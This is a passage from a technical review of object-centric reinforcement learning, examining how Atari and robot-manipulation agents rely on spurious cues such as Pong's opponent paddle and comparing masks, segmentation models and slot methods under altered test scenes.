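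SCoBots and pixel agents that had mastered the normal game fell to about the level of random play when the opponent was hidden, and so did a separate set of DQN agents. Difficulty cannot explain the failure, because agents trained directly on the altered versions played as well as agents in the original game, according to earlier HackAtari results cited by Blüml and colleagues.

### Taking the opponent out of the input

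The researchers could also correct the agent because its design was readable, and they describe the correction in two ways. In their account of the method, a person deletes the vertical distance between the two paddles from the relations, but in the experiment the person deletes the opponent altogether.

The difference matters because a neural network that still receives both paddles' positions can subtract one from the other. The study's own tests support this. When the researchers removed all the ready-made relations, the neural-network agents did significantly worse in only one of nine games, while the decision trees did worse in six. A network could therefore still learn the shortcut if only one relation were deleted, but not if the object itself were.

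In normal Pong, the corrected SCoBots scored 17.5 on average (standard deviation 1.8), against 17.2 for uncorrected ones and 16.4 for pixel agents. Hiding the opponent from them did not lower their score, although in principle an agent needs to know where the opponent is to aim. Delfosse and colleagues explain that this opponent struggles to catch steep shots, so an agent can win without knowing the opponent's position. The missing information would probably matter more against a more skilled opponent.

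The corrected agents could also play Hidden Enemy, though the paper shows those scores only in a chart. Their success follows from the design, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input whether or not the opponent is visible. A binary mask is similarly unaffected by new colours. The more informative finding is that an agent can still learn to win without the opponent's position.

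This remedy requires someone to know which object is misleading. Another approach in the same study kept the opponent in view and gave the agent an extra reward for staying level with the ball. The extra reward was meant to speed up learning, because a player that moves at random waits about 2,230 steps for a reward in Pong. With it, agents hit winning shots 2.7 times as often early in training, and the researchers observed that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. The designer still has to know that the ball matters, but not which other object the agent might rely on instead.

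### The same tests with masked inputs

Blüml and colleagues argue in the OCCAM study that fixing the Pong shortcut requires neither a readable agent nor human correction. Their masked agents could still see the opponent, yet coped much better with the altered games than pixel agents did. The researchers present this result as contradicting the claim that the fix requires symbolic extraction, which describes the scene as objects with properties and relations.

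Every agent in the table scored 21 in the normal game when sticky actions were off. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows scores with sticky actions on, in both the normal game and Lazy Enemy.

| Input | Lazy Enemy | Range | Hidden Enemy | With sticky actions: normal → Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4.4 | −11 to 0 | not reported | 16.9 → −7.1 |
| Object mask | 20.0 | 20 to 20 | 21 | 18.3 → 12.1 |
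| Binary mask | 11.3 | −2 to 20 | 21 | 19.0 → 11.6 |
| Class mask | 8.3 | 3 to 14 | 21 | 19.3 → 2.6 |
| Object channels | 12.4 | −1 to 20 | 21 | 19.3 → 16.9 |
| Object list | −21.0 | −21 to −21 | −20.9 | 18.8 → −19.3 |

All four masks beat pixels in Lazy Enemy, with and without sticky actions, and this is the most secure result in the table. The pixel agent still returned many balls, since its score of −4.4 corresponds to losing by about 21 points to 17. Either it made some use of the ball or the frozen paddle was often close enough to the right height.

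Across the two altered games, masking probably weakened the shortcut without removing it. The masked agents' winning margin did not shrink when the paddle disappeared, so they could find the ball without it. When the paddle stayed visible in the wrong place, their margin shrank by between 1 and 13 points. They must have missed balls, because a badly aimed return prolongs the rally but doesn't give the opponent a point. Perhaps the paddle misled them, or longer rallies produced unfamiliar shots.

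The agent using the object list failed both tests. In Hidden Enemy, it could have failed because unusual values appeared where the opponent's coordinates normally are. That explanation doesn't work for Lazy Enemy, where the agent lost every point even though every number stayed within its usual range.

The masked agents' perfect scores have no direct comparison, which weakens the claim that masks are enough. The Hidden Enemy column has no score for pixel agents, although the paper's text says they deteriorate badly in that test. The best evidence that they do comes from the SCoBots study, whose pixel agents trained for half as many frames with different software.

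Each row is also based on only three training runs. The binary mask's range of −2 to 20 would be consistent with some runs learning to follow the ball and others not, in which case the average of 11 describes neither group. Ten games per run do little to help, particularly without sticky actions, because one agent's games may then be very similar.

The ranking of the masks also changed with sticky actions. The object mask did best without them, although it is the least abstract of the four and keeps each object's own shade. With sticky actions, object channels did best. Class masks hold nearly the same information as channels but did much worse (2.6 against 16.9). These results do not support the idea that more abstraction gives more protection.

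Pixel agents trained with other algorithms had mixed results. Without sticky actions, a C51 agent scored 20.8 in the normal game and 18.0 in Lazy Enemy, where it did better than agents using three of the four masks. A DQN agent dropped from 21 to 3.4. An agent can apparently learn from pixels without relying on the shortcut, and the choice of algorithm may matter as much as the mask.

However, C51 did not show this resistance in the HackAtari tests. Blüml and colleagues used sticky actions and agents trained for 200 million frames. Their C51 agents came from the same public collection as those in the OCCAM study.

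| Pixel agent | Normal Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Only IMPALA's score held steady, and it was mediocre to begin with. PPO did worse here than in the OCCAM study, where it trained for 40 million frames and scored −7.1 under sticky actions. Longer training may make PPO rely more on the shortcut, but the agents may also have differed in design, because the HackAtari paper describes its PPO network in two inconsistent ways. The masked agents were trained for only 40 million frames, and their advantage might not last with five times as much training.

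### Ratios of negative scores

The OCCAM study's game-normalised score divides the score in the changed game by the score in the original game, so it becomes even less reliable when the original score is small or negative.

The DQN agent in the table above fell from 19 to −15, a ratio of −0.79. The C51 agent fell from 5 to −13, a ratio of −2.6. By this measure C51 did more than three times as badly, although its score fell by 18 points while DQN's fell by 34, and it finished with a higher score. An agent that fell from −5 to −15 would get a ratio of 3, as if its performance had tripled.

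*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by measuring every score from the lowest one possible:

retained performance = (changed score − minimum) / (original score − minimum)

The minimum score in Pong is −21. Using this minimum, DQN retains 6/40, or 0.15, and C51 retains 8/26, or 0.31, which puts them in the right order. For the OCCAM agents without sticky actions, the formula gives 0.40 for pixels (the simple ratio is −0.21), 0.98 for the object mask, 0.77 for the binary mask, 0.70 for the class mask, 0.80 for channels and 0 for the object list.

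Those six agents all started from 21, so both formulas rank them in the same order, and the comparison of masks with pixels in Pong holds under either formula. The choice matters more for averages across games, where a single negative ratio can cancel out good results from other games.

### Why a mask might weaken the shortcut

Blüml and colleagues attribute the masked agents' success to a more readable ball combined with convolutional filters, which favour things that are close together. The scores give rough support to the idea that both are needed. The object-list agent did worst even though it receives the ball's exact position with no background, so a readable ball is not sufficient. The pixel agent has convolutional filters like those of the masked agents but did not do well, so the filters are not sufficient either. Among the PPO agents, only those with masks had both advantages, and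 only they did well.

This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it. The list agent also received two frames instead of the four the others received, and it used a different kind of network. The object mask beat object channels in one condition, although channels should make the ball at least as easy to read. C51 scored 18.0 with filters and no mask. The explanation also requires masking to improve the network's reading of the ball more than its reading of the paddle, as in the least-squares example, but nobody has measured either in these agents.

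Researchers could test how precisely the ball's height can be recovered from the inner layers of a pixel network and of a masked one. They could also take a single frame, move only the opponent's paddle, and record how often the agent's action changes. This second test would measure reliance on the paddle without the complications of a whole game.

Chance could easily explain the ranking of the masks, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between masks and pixels, which appears with all four masks. The results with sticky actions are not independent confirmation, because the researchers tested the same trained agents both times. The comparison includes only twelve masked training runs and three pixel runs, all in one game.

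### The causal objection

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, even though four of the six authors also worked on OCCAM. They argue that representing a scene as objects does not break the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball. An agent can follow the opponent in a list of coordinates as easily as on a screen.

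Their argument is about symbolic descriptions, and the object list's score of −21 supports it. The better results for masks are also compatible with it. Extracting objects leaves the correlation in the data, but whether a network exploits that correlation depends on how the network learns.

Dillies and colleagues propose giving the agent a causal world model, which is a set of rules for what makes each object move. An agent with the right rules could work out that the ball drives the opponent's paddle and that moving the paddle would leave the ball where it is. Their method, COMET, derives such rules from a recorded game:

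1. It extracts the objects and looks for the memory cell behind each property. It does this by symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. The ball's height might equal the value of one cell minus 14.
2. It looks for the formula that updates this cell. If the new value is the old value plus the value of another cell, the other cell holds the ball's vertical speed.
3. It repeats the search for each newly discovered cell until no more turn up.
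4. A language model gives the cells readable names.

From one game of about 8,000 steps, played by a person, COMET correctly identified the memory cells for the ball's position and speed in Pong. However, it produced a wrong rule for the opponent's paddle, in which the paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The real rule compares the heights of the paddle and the ball and moves the paddle towards the ball. The two speeds match so often that the wrong formula fitted the recording well, and the search selected it because it was simpler. The same correlation misleads the agents, and COMET was intended to find the real rule behind it.

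An intervention could correct the mistake. If someone changes the ball's speed in memory and the paddle's movement does not change with it, the formula must be wrong. Suau and colleagues use the same distinction between observing and intervening to define policy confounding. Dillies and colleagues made such changes by hand to check their results but left building them into COMET to future work. They did not train an agent on the extracted rules, so there is no evidence yet that the rules would prevent the shortcut. The method also needs access to the program's internal memory, which limits it to simulated environments.

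### Stationary cars and swapped boxers

Results from other games suggest that the improvement in Lazy Enemy does not extend to game-logic changes in general. In one modified version of Freeway in the OCCAM study, all the cars stand at the edge of the screen, leaving the road clear. The pixel agent's score fell from 32 to 7 and the channel agent's from 33 to 8. The class-mask agent dropped to 5, while agents with object masks, binary masks or object lists never got across. When the cars stopped and started instead, every agent scored between 7 and 13.

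Masks could hardly have helped here, because the cars' positions are a causal cue and every mask preserves them. An agent that has learned to move when a gap opens in the traffic may wait indefinitely when nothing moves. This problem differs from following the wrong object, and more varied training may solve it. Without a mask, C51 scored 33 on the clear road, almost the same as its normal 34, which again shows how much these results vary between algorithms.

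We can learn little about masks from Frostbite, another game in these tests. With pixels or any of the masks, PPO scored only about 50 in the normal game, against 2,409 for DQN and 3,613 for C51. When the ice floes stopped moving, the PPO agents' scores fell to 10 or less, which is an almost total loss as a ratio, but these agents had barely learned to play in the first place. Some game-logic changes did little or no harm. When the player in Bowling started closer to the pins, scores changed by at most about three points with every input.

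The HackAtari study tested a wider range of object-based agents, including SCoBots. Blüml and colleagues found that SCoBots lost about 20% of their human-normalised score across all the variations, the smallest loss of any agent. SCoBots' performance fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. In Freeway, their score rose from 30 to 41 when the cars were stationary. In BankHeist, however, two extra police cars reduced their score from 720 to 108, and agents with masks or pixels scored nothing. The scores of all the object-based agents fell sharply under most of the behaviour changes, and the researchers conclude that object-based inputs help but are not enough.

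The 20% figure partly reflects a low starting point. SCoBots scored 51 in normal Boxing and 21 in normal Breakout, compared with 99 and 391 for the pixel-based PPO agent. An agent with a less developed strategy may have less performance to lose when the game changes.

One Boxing variation shows that removing a cue can make another object property more misleading. When the two boxers swapped starting positions, the pixel agent's score fell from 99 to 57, but the binary-mask agent's fell from 96 to −65. As in the test that started the player in a different corner, the binary-mask agent, whose input has no labels, may have relied on its usual position to identify itself. Agents with labelled inputs did better, scoring 29 with class masks and 37 with channels. Missing labels can't fully explain the drop, because the object-mask agent's input keeps the boxers' shades and its score still fell from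 94 to −53. The pixel agent also had five times as much training as the masked agents.

FishingDerby gave the opposite result. When the fish appeared on different sides, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 41 to −98, while the object-mask agent's barely changed, from 20 to 23. A mask can therefore be much better or much worse than pixels when the layout changes, and the size of the change is a poor guide to which.

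### Positions relative to the player

The poor results for object lists may be due partly to how the lists describe position. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* replaces positions on the screen with positions relative to one chosen object, the anchor. In most Atari games the anchor is the player. For an object at position pᵢ with velocity vᵢ, the agent receives

Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor and Δvᵢ = vᵢ − v_anchor

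The study calls this input ORCA (object-relative coordinates fixed to anchor). In ORCA, an object five pixels to the player's right has the same description wherever the player is on the screen, so the agent needs to learn the correct response only once. The ORBiT agent combines ORCA with a transformer, a network that can compare the members of a set in any order.

The experiments used 13 Atari games, 40 million training frames and five training runs per agent. The table shows average human-normalised scores in the original games, followed by the loss of performance in ten altered HackAtari games and in ten games where the whole picture shifted.

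| Agent | Original games | Loss in altered games | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

Relative positions improved both kinds of network, and only ORBiT reached human level. Relative positions keep the networks stable when the picture shifts because moving every object by the same amount leaves the differences between their positions unchanged. The altered games are therefore a more meaningful test. In those games, relative positions made object lists far more robust, but ORBiT's advantage over pixels was only three percentage points. Shuffling the order of the objects in the list reduced the simple networks' performance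 by 85% to 93% and had almost no effect on the transformers.

The gains were larger outside Atari. In simulated table football, ORBiT used the ball as its anchor and played against an otherwise identical transformer that used absolute positions, which scored only 73 of 50,000 goals. In Tag, a simple game in which the agent chases a target among moving distractors, ORBiT made 22.4 catches in 500 steps, compared with 1.8 for the version with absolute positions. The number of catches depended heavily on the anchor, with 20.7 when it was the target, 1.4 when it was a fixed landmark and 0.7 when it was a distractor.

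After training with five distractors in Tag, ORBiT did just as well with none or with ten. This shows that it can ignore irrelevant objects. The opponent's paddle in Pong is much harder to learn to ignore because it reveals where the ball is, whereas the distractors in Tag did not reveal where the target was.

Relative positions do not remove that correlation. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 40 and both the ball and the opponent are at height 60. With its own paddle as the anchor, the agent receives a vertical difference of 20 for each, and it can use either to decide how far to move. If a lazy opponent then stays at 90, the difference for the opponent becomes 50, while the difference for the ball remains 20. The misleading input is the vertical distance between the paddles, which the SCoBots tree also used for its shortcut. ORCA gives the agent this distance directly, along with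 the correct one to the ball. An average over ten altered games cannot show which of the two the agent follows in Pong.

The study also relies on a person to choose the anchor and on an error-free extractor, since the Atari object positions came from the console's memory. SCoBots provide some evidence that the extractor need not be perfect. Delfosse and colleagues trained neural-network versions with 5% of objects missing and random position errors of about three pixels, and the agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But a real detector may fail systematically on particular colours or backgrounds rather than at random.

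## Learned masks, segmentation models and slots in reinforcement learning

The masked Atari agents very probably got their object positions from the console's memory. A robot has only its camera image, so it has to find the objects in the pixels. Researchers have tried three substitutes for ready-made boxes: a mask trained on reward together with the agent, a segmentation model already trained to outline objects in other images, and a network that divides each image into slots without labels. All three start from coloured pixels and can pass some of the colour on, so they lack the guarantee that made binary masks so stable.

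The main alternative to object-centric inputs is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The OCCAM study did not test it. Data augmentation needs no object extractor, but someone has to choose the alterations, and altering the images does not change how objects behave. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle still follows the ball after the game is recoloured.

### Masks trained on reward

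*MaDi* (2023), by Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, adds a small network called the Masker to an actor-critic agent. In such an agent, an actor chooses the actions and a critic predicts the return that will follow. The training algorithm is usually SAC (soft actor-critic), which also encourages the actor to keep its actions varied. Training repeats five steps:

1. The Masker takes the current image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
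2. The agent multiplies each pixel by its number, so 0 turns the pixel black and 1 leaves it unchanged.
3. An encoder turns the dimmed image into features, from which the actor picks an action.
4. The agent stores the image, the action, the reward and the next image.
5. It draws a batch of stored experience, with or without augmentation, and uses the critic's prediction errors to adjust the critic, the encoder and the Masker.

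Nobody shows the Masker where the objects are. It learns to keep a pixel bright if that helps the critic predict the return.

*A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) applies a simpler learned mask to a list of measurements, such as joint angles, instead of an image. Each measurement has one adjustable number θ, and the agent multiplies the measurement by σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which starts at 0.5 and can move towards 0 or 1. The same multipliers apply at every time step, whereas the Masker computes a new mask for every image. Either the actor's or the critic's errors can train the multipliers, but returns fell almost to zero when both did so at once.

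Senapati and Hanna added 40 irrelevant variables to each of 12 simulated movement tasks, half of them random noise and half fixed functions of the agent's action. Across three training algorithms, masked agents learned faster than unmasked ones and came close to agents that received only the relevant measurements. The simple mask did better than *MaDi*'s with SAC and about equally well with TD3, another actor-critic algorithm. On an easy reaching task, all but two of the multipliers settled near 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the multipliers stayed between those values, but the relevant measurements still had higher multipliers than the others.

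Irrelevant inputs can slow learning even when data is unlimited. Senapati and Hanna showed this in a linear example where every update uses the exact average over the data. The distractor slows learning because it temporarily stands in for a constant that the model has not yet learned. Their distractor ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. If it averaged zero, this interference would disappear from their equations, which suggests that rescaling the inputs to average zero would remove some of the problem without a mask.

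### How reward preserves a spurious cue

The same equations show why a mask of this kind can fail against a real shortcut. For an input z with network weight w, each training step changes θ by

−η × w × σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) × average of [(prediction − target) × z]

where η is the step size. The last factor decides the direction. A distractor that is unrelated to the target mostly adds error, so the updates tend to turn it down. If z rises and falls with the target and the prediction is still too weak, the factor is negative, and with a positive w the multiplier goes up. The formula contains no term for whether z causes the target or only accompanies it.

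Suppose the target is 2X, where X is a causal cue with mean 0 and variance 1, and a spurious cue Z equals X throughout training. The mask keeps Z because Z is useful, and both inputs receive identical updates. If they start with the same positive weight, each ends up supplying half of the prediction, and the training error is zero. Song and colleagues derived the same even split for an agent trained on a single level. Once Z varies independently of X with the same variance, the average squared error rises to 2.

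Augmentation can supply the missing signal. If random recolouring makes a colour cue unreliable during training, the cue no longer reduces the critic's error, so training can teach the mask to dim it. Reward-trained masks and augmentation are therefore complements as much as alternatives, and *MaDi*'s algorithm can include both.

### When the mask itself does not generalise

A learned mask can also fail on images unlike those it was trained on. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, 2026) point out that the network that computes the mask takes the whole image as input, including the parts it is supposed to remove. A new background may therefore change the mask over the player or an enemy, even though the mask is meant to make the policy robust to such changes.

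Their alternative puts the mask inside the policy network:

1. A convolutional network turns the screen into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens, each with a label for its position.
2. Attention layers let tokens exchange information. For every pair of tokens, the network calculates a probability of keeping their connection and then draws a yes or no.
3. The program counts the active paths along which information can travel from the tokens through all the layers to the action.
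4. Training adds the penalty (α − active paths / possible paths)², where α is the share of paths the designer wants to keep. The main experiments used 5%.

Whether the first layer connects two tokens depends only on those two tokens, so unfamiliar scenery elsewhere on the screen cannot affect the connection. Later layers receive mixtures of tokens, but the penalty keeps those mixtures small.

Horsch and colleagues tested the method on ten games from Procgen, a benchmark of games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained with PPO on 200 levels and then played 100 new ones, with ten training runs per method. The table shows average scores on training and new levels for five of the games. The pixel mask follows the *MaDi* design.

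| Game | Convolutional network | Attention, no mask | Attention, pixel mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.9 → 2.2 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 6.8 → 4.9 | 13.2 → 11.0 |
| BigFish | 9.7 → 2.4 | 14.4 → 11.3 | 15.8 → 12.0 | 26.5 → 21.6 |
| Chaser | 7.8 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 2.7 | 2.3 → 2.3 | 9.3 → 8.7 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 → 8.9 | 9.7 → 8.4 | 9.3 → 8.2 | 9.5 → 8.8 |
| Maze | 9.3 → 4.7 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 9.8 → 5.4 |

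On new levels, the pixel mask beat the same network without a mask in four of the ten games and did worse in the other six, mostly by small amounts. Sparse attention had the highest score in nine games. These results support the criticism of pixel masks, but the training scores make the reason less clear. In Dodgeball, sparse attention kept 83% of its training score on new levels, compared with 72% for unmasked attention, but it already had most of its lead on the training levels. In Maze, it almost mastered the training levels but kept only 55% of that score on new ones, a much larger drop than unmasked attention had. Sparse attention seems to improve these agents' learning in general and to have a smaller, less consistent effect on how well their skill transfers.

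The penalty also doesn't separate good information from bad. It limits how many connections the agent uses, and a budget of 5% would easily leave room for tracking the opponent's paddle in Pong. The comparison also leaves out augmentation, so it doesn't show whether training on randomly altered images would have helped the convolutional network as much.

### Borrowing a segmentation model

A segmentation model trained on millions of unrelated photographs is trained without the agent's reward, so it should not favour a cue merely because the cue predicts reward. The usual starting point is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 11 million labelled images to outline whatever a user indicates with a point or a box. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023), by Wang, Ze and colleagues, used SAM in a method called SAM-G. According to *SegDAC*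 (Brown and Berseth, 2025), SAM-G starts from one reference picture on which a person has marked the important objects. It finds matching points in each new image, passes them to SAM as prompts, and gives the agent an image containing only the outlined objects. SAM-G also trains with augmentation.

Focus-Then-Decide, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't use the marked picture. SAM divides the whole scene into segments, the agent learns a relevance score for each, and the method recombines the weighted segments into an image. The designer has to set the number of segments for each task, and the method needs training objectives besides reward.

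Brown and Berseth's own method, SegDAC, appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2026. It needs neither a marked picture nor augmentation, and it never rebuilds an image:

1. A person writes a few words for the task, such as "background, robot, gripper, small box, target".
2. YOLO-World, a detector that accepts free text, draws boxes around regions that might match the words.
3. A fast version of SAM outlines the object in each box. It uses only the box's coordinates, so a wrong label does no harm. A simple filter then removes specks and fills small holes.
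4. SAM's encoder has already described the image as a grid of patches. For each outline, the program averages the patches that overlap it by at least four pixels, which gives one vector, or object token.
5. The agent adds the box's coordinates to each token and includes one more token for the robot's joint readings.
6. The actor and the critic are transformers that accept any number of tokens, typically between 5 and 25. They learn with ordinary SAC while the detector and SAM stay fixed.

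The binary masks in Atari deleted the background, but SegDAC includes the word "background" in its text prompts. Brown and Berseth found that including it raised scores in the altered scenes by about 9%, apparently because the agent got practice in ignoring irrelevant segments. The object tokens can also carry information about their surroundings, since SAM's encoder mixes information from the whole image into every patch. SegDAC's actor and critic therefore have to learn from reward what to ignore, as *MaDi*'s Masker does. SegDAC's advantage has to come from giving them better inputs, and the agent could still learn to rely on a colour that reliably predicted reward.

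### SegDAC under altered scenes

Brown and Berseth tested agents on eight simulated manipulation tasks, such as pushing a cube to a target or placing an apple in a bowl. Six tasks used a robot arm and two used a humanoid. All agents trained for a million steps on the normal scenes. Brown and Berseth then altered the camera, the lighting, or the colour or texture of one part of the scene, in up to 12 ways per task. Easy changes stayed close to the original. Medium changes looked clearly different but did not include confusing combinations. Hard changes were designed to confuse the agents, for example by giving the table the cube's colour or printing the target's pattern on every face of the cube.

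SegDAC beat the earlier methods by 15% on easy changes, 66% on medium ones and 88% on hard ones. The table shows average returns under selected hard changes, calculated for this report from the published results for each task. The maximum return is 1. DrQ-v2 augments its images only by shifting them slightly, while SADA uses a broader and stronger set of alterations.

| Hard change | DrQ-v2 | SADA | *MaDi* | SAM-G | SegDAC |
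|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Ground colour | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Table colour | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Table texture | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Colour of the handled object | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Texture of the handled object | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Lighting colour | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
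| Camera position | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

*MaDi* kept about three quarters of its return when the ground changed colour but only about a quarter when the handled object did. Object masks in Atari had a similar weakness. *MaDi* also did badly when the table changed colour, although the table, like the ground, is background. This may be the failure that Horsch and colleagues describe, in which an unfamiliar surface disrupts the mask over the objects on it, but nobody inspected the masks to check.

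SAM-G started with a low return and lost comparatively little of it. On four of the eight tasks, its original return was below a quarter of the maximum, so it could not fall much further. With a new table texture, SAM-G kept about two thirds of its original return and SegDAC kept about one third. SegDAC's 88% lead over SAM-G therefore combines better robustness with better play in the normal scenes.

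SegDAC's clearest weakness is changes in table texture. It had the best return on only two of the eight tasks, and its return on the cube-pulling task fell by 92%, to 0.04. Object-centric inputs are supposed to make the table's appearance irrelevant. Either the detector and SAM outlined the wrong regions on the patterned surface, or the pattern leaked into the object tokens. Counting the missed and false segments would distinguish the two explanations. Every method performed poorly when the camera moved, and most of SegDAC's lead there comes from one task, in which the humanoid carries a box. SegDAC's return on that task stayed at 0.27 or 0.28 under all the hard changes, so the agent may rely mostly on its joint readings and very little on the image.

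One failure looks like a true shortcut. When the table turned the same blue as the cube, the *MaDi* agent moved towards the target as if it already had the cube in its gripper, while the real cube stayed where it was. The agent's behaviour was still organised, but it followed the misleading colour, much as the CoinRun agents ran past the coin. SegDAC pushed the real cube, and its return rose from 0.45 to 0.60, which Brown and Berseth do not explain.

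### How far the comparison with augmentation goes

SADA, the strongest augmentation method in these tests, lost 59% of its return under hard changes. But it beat SegDAC on four of the eight tasks when the camera's view was moderately wider or narrower. Augmentation can work well when its alterations resemble the changes the agent later faces.

The comparison is uneven. SegDAC received images of 512 by 512 pixels, with about 37 times as many pixels as the 84 by 84 images given to the other agents, and Brown and Berseth report that it did noticeably worse at lower resolutions. SegDAC also used perception models already trained on vast numbers of other images, which SADA and DrQ-v2 lacked. The most direct augmentation against the visual changes in the tests would be to train agents in scenes where the simulator repaints the cube, the table and the ground themselves. The simulator could evidently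 do this, because the tests depended on it, but no agent was trained this way.

Brown and Berseth also tested which parts of SegDAC mattered. Without the box coordinates, agents learned more slowly and less consistently on the three tasks tested. A fixed limit of five segments did no harm on the cube-pushing task, but it made the agent fall behind on the apple task after about 600,000 steps. Replacing the object tokens with a single average over the whole image made agents worse on seven of the eight tasks and no better on the other. This suggests that SAM's features alone do not explain SegDAC's success, though this test also replaced the transformer with a simpler network. Replacing the prompt words with synonyms made no consistent difference.

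These experiments measured learning in the normal scenes, and only the one with the word "background" measured performance in altered scenes. So we know which parts help SegDAC learn its tasks, but not which parts protect it when the scene changes.

### Missed objects and computing time

SegDAC's segments varied considerably, with their number ranging from 5 to 21 in a single attempt at the apple task. Parts of the robot's arm merged and split between frames, and important objects sometimes vanished. The agent often coped with these changes. Brown and Berseth suggest that it had seen incomplete scenes throughout training, and that the remaining tokens still held traces of the missing object because the encoder had mixed information across the image. If the second explanation is right, an object's tokens can also hold traces of a misleading background.

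The evidence for this tolerance is a set of example episodes, with no measured error rate, and it concerns intermittent errors. If a patterned table confuses the detector in every frame, the agent never gets a good frame that would let it recover, and the detector can't learn from the failure because it isn't trained on reward. Reducing random misses would do little to fix this.

Computing time limits all the methods that run SAM inside the training loop. Most of SAM's delay comes from its image encoder, which has to process every new frame. SegDAC takes about 24 hours to train for a million steps on one data-centre graphics processor, even though it uses a version of SAM that its developers report to be 48 times faster than the original. It stores the finished tokens so that it never has to process an image twice. Brown and Berseth measured SegDAC's training speed at about 1.8 times that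 of SAM-G and 5.8 times that of Focus-Then-Decide. Augmentation takes much less computing time because it needs no second model. Computing time matters particularly for research on shortcuts, because finding one usually takes many training runs with small variations.

### Slots without labels

Slot methods need neither prompt words nor labelled photographs. In Slot Attention, the best-known of them, a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete over several rounds to represent different parts of an image. A decoder then reconstructs the image from the slots, and the whole system learns by reducing the reconstruction error. Ideally, each slot ends up representing one object.

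Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this helps an agent. They first trained slot models on images of randomly placed shapes, with no task or reward. They then fed the slots to a transformer and trained a policy on top with PPO for two million steps, with three runs per method. Four tasks took place in a flat world of coloured shapes:

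- In Object Goal, the agent has to reach a blue square without touching anything else. Almost every method succeeded more than 80% of the time, including an ordinary convolutional network, so slots brought no clear benefit.
- In Object Interaction, it has to push the blue square to a fixed place. An ordinary convolutional network reached about 80%. So did SLATE, a slot model with a transformer as its decoder, but the other pretrained slot models failed.
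- In Object Comparison and Property Comparison, it has to find the odd one out. Most slot models did about as well as an agent that received the true list of objects, while methods that split the image into a fixed grid failed.

Slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects, but its success also depended on the network that processed the slots. With SLATE's slots, the agent succeeded in 98% of Object Comparison episodes when it used a transformer and in 24% when it used a plain network.

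Yoon and colleagues also tested the agents with colours they had not seen in training. In the first two tasks only the obstacles changed colour, and most agents performed about as well as before. In the comparison tasks, every method that had learned anything got much worse, though the slot agents held up better in most cases. The agent with the true object list dropped from nearly 100% to 30% or less, because the list identified each kind of object by a number and the new colours introduced new numbers. The same problem may explain why the redrawn enemies in Amidar hurt the agents with object channels.

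A slot must encode its object's colour so that the decoder can redraw the object. In that respect slots resemble object masks more than binary masks, and colour cues stay available to the agent. Slots seem to help agents learn even when they don't outline objects accurately. In a fifth task, where a robot finger had to touch a particular block, SLATE divided some objects between slots and captured the finger poorly, but the agent using its slots still learned faster and succeeded more often than agents with a convolutional network or the true object list.

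### Attention to "causal" objects

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, add a step that chooses among the slots. Their agent, STICA, learns slots while it learns the task and keeps one separate vector for the unchanging background. A transformer predicts how the slots will change and what reward will follow, and the agent practises on these predictions. A small network gives each slot k a score pₖ between 0 and 1 for how much it matters to the decision. The agent multiplies the attention that its action pays to the slot by pₖ and rescales the results. Attention between slots i and j is multiplied by

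pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

so slots with similar high or low scores mainly exchange information with each other. If two slots have equal attention at first and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first ends up with nine times the influence of the second.

Nishimoto and Matsubara call the scores causal but state that they mean dependence between tokens, not causal inference. Nobody intervenes on an object to see whether the outcome changes, and the policy and critic that use the scores train on predicted reward. In Pong, the opponent's paddle could get a high score because it helps predict where the ball is.

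On eight navigation tasks from Safety Gym, which simulates rooms full of obstacles, STICA averaged 11.9 points and DreamerV3, a leading agent that predicts the scene as a whole, averaged 10.2. STICA's lead was largest where it had to press one particular button among several, but on the simplest task DreamerV3 scored 19.1 to STICA's 13.6. When the researchers removed parts of STICA in two tasks, they found that slots in the predictive model made little difference by themselves, while the attention scores made a large difference. Attention maps show STICA's critic concentrating on the target, but no test changed the scene's appearance or separated a misleading object from the reward. The results are therefore good evidence of faster learning and better play, but they don't show whether STICA relies less on spurious cues.

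### Distractors and cues that predict reward

The studies differ in how close they come to a real test of reliance on a spurious cue.

| Study | Change after training | Did a misleading feature predict reward in training? |
|---|---|---|
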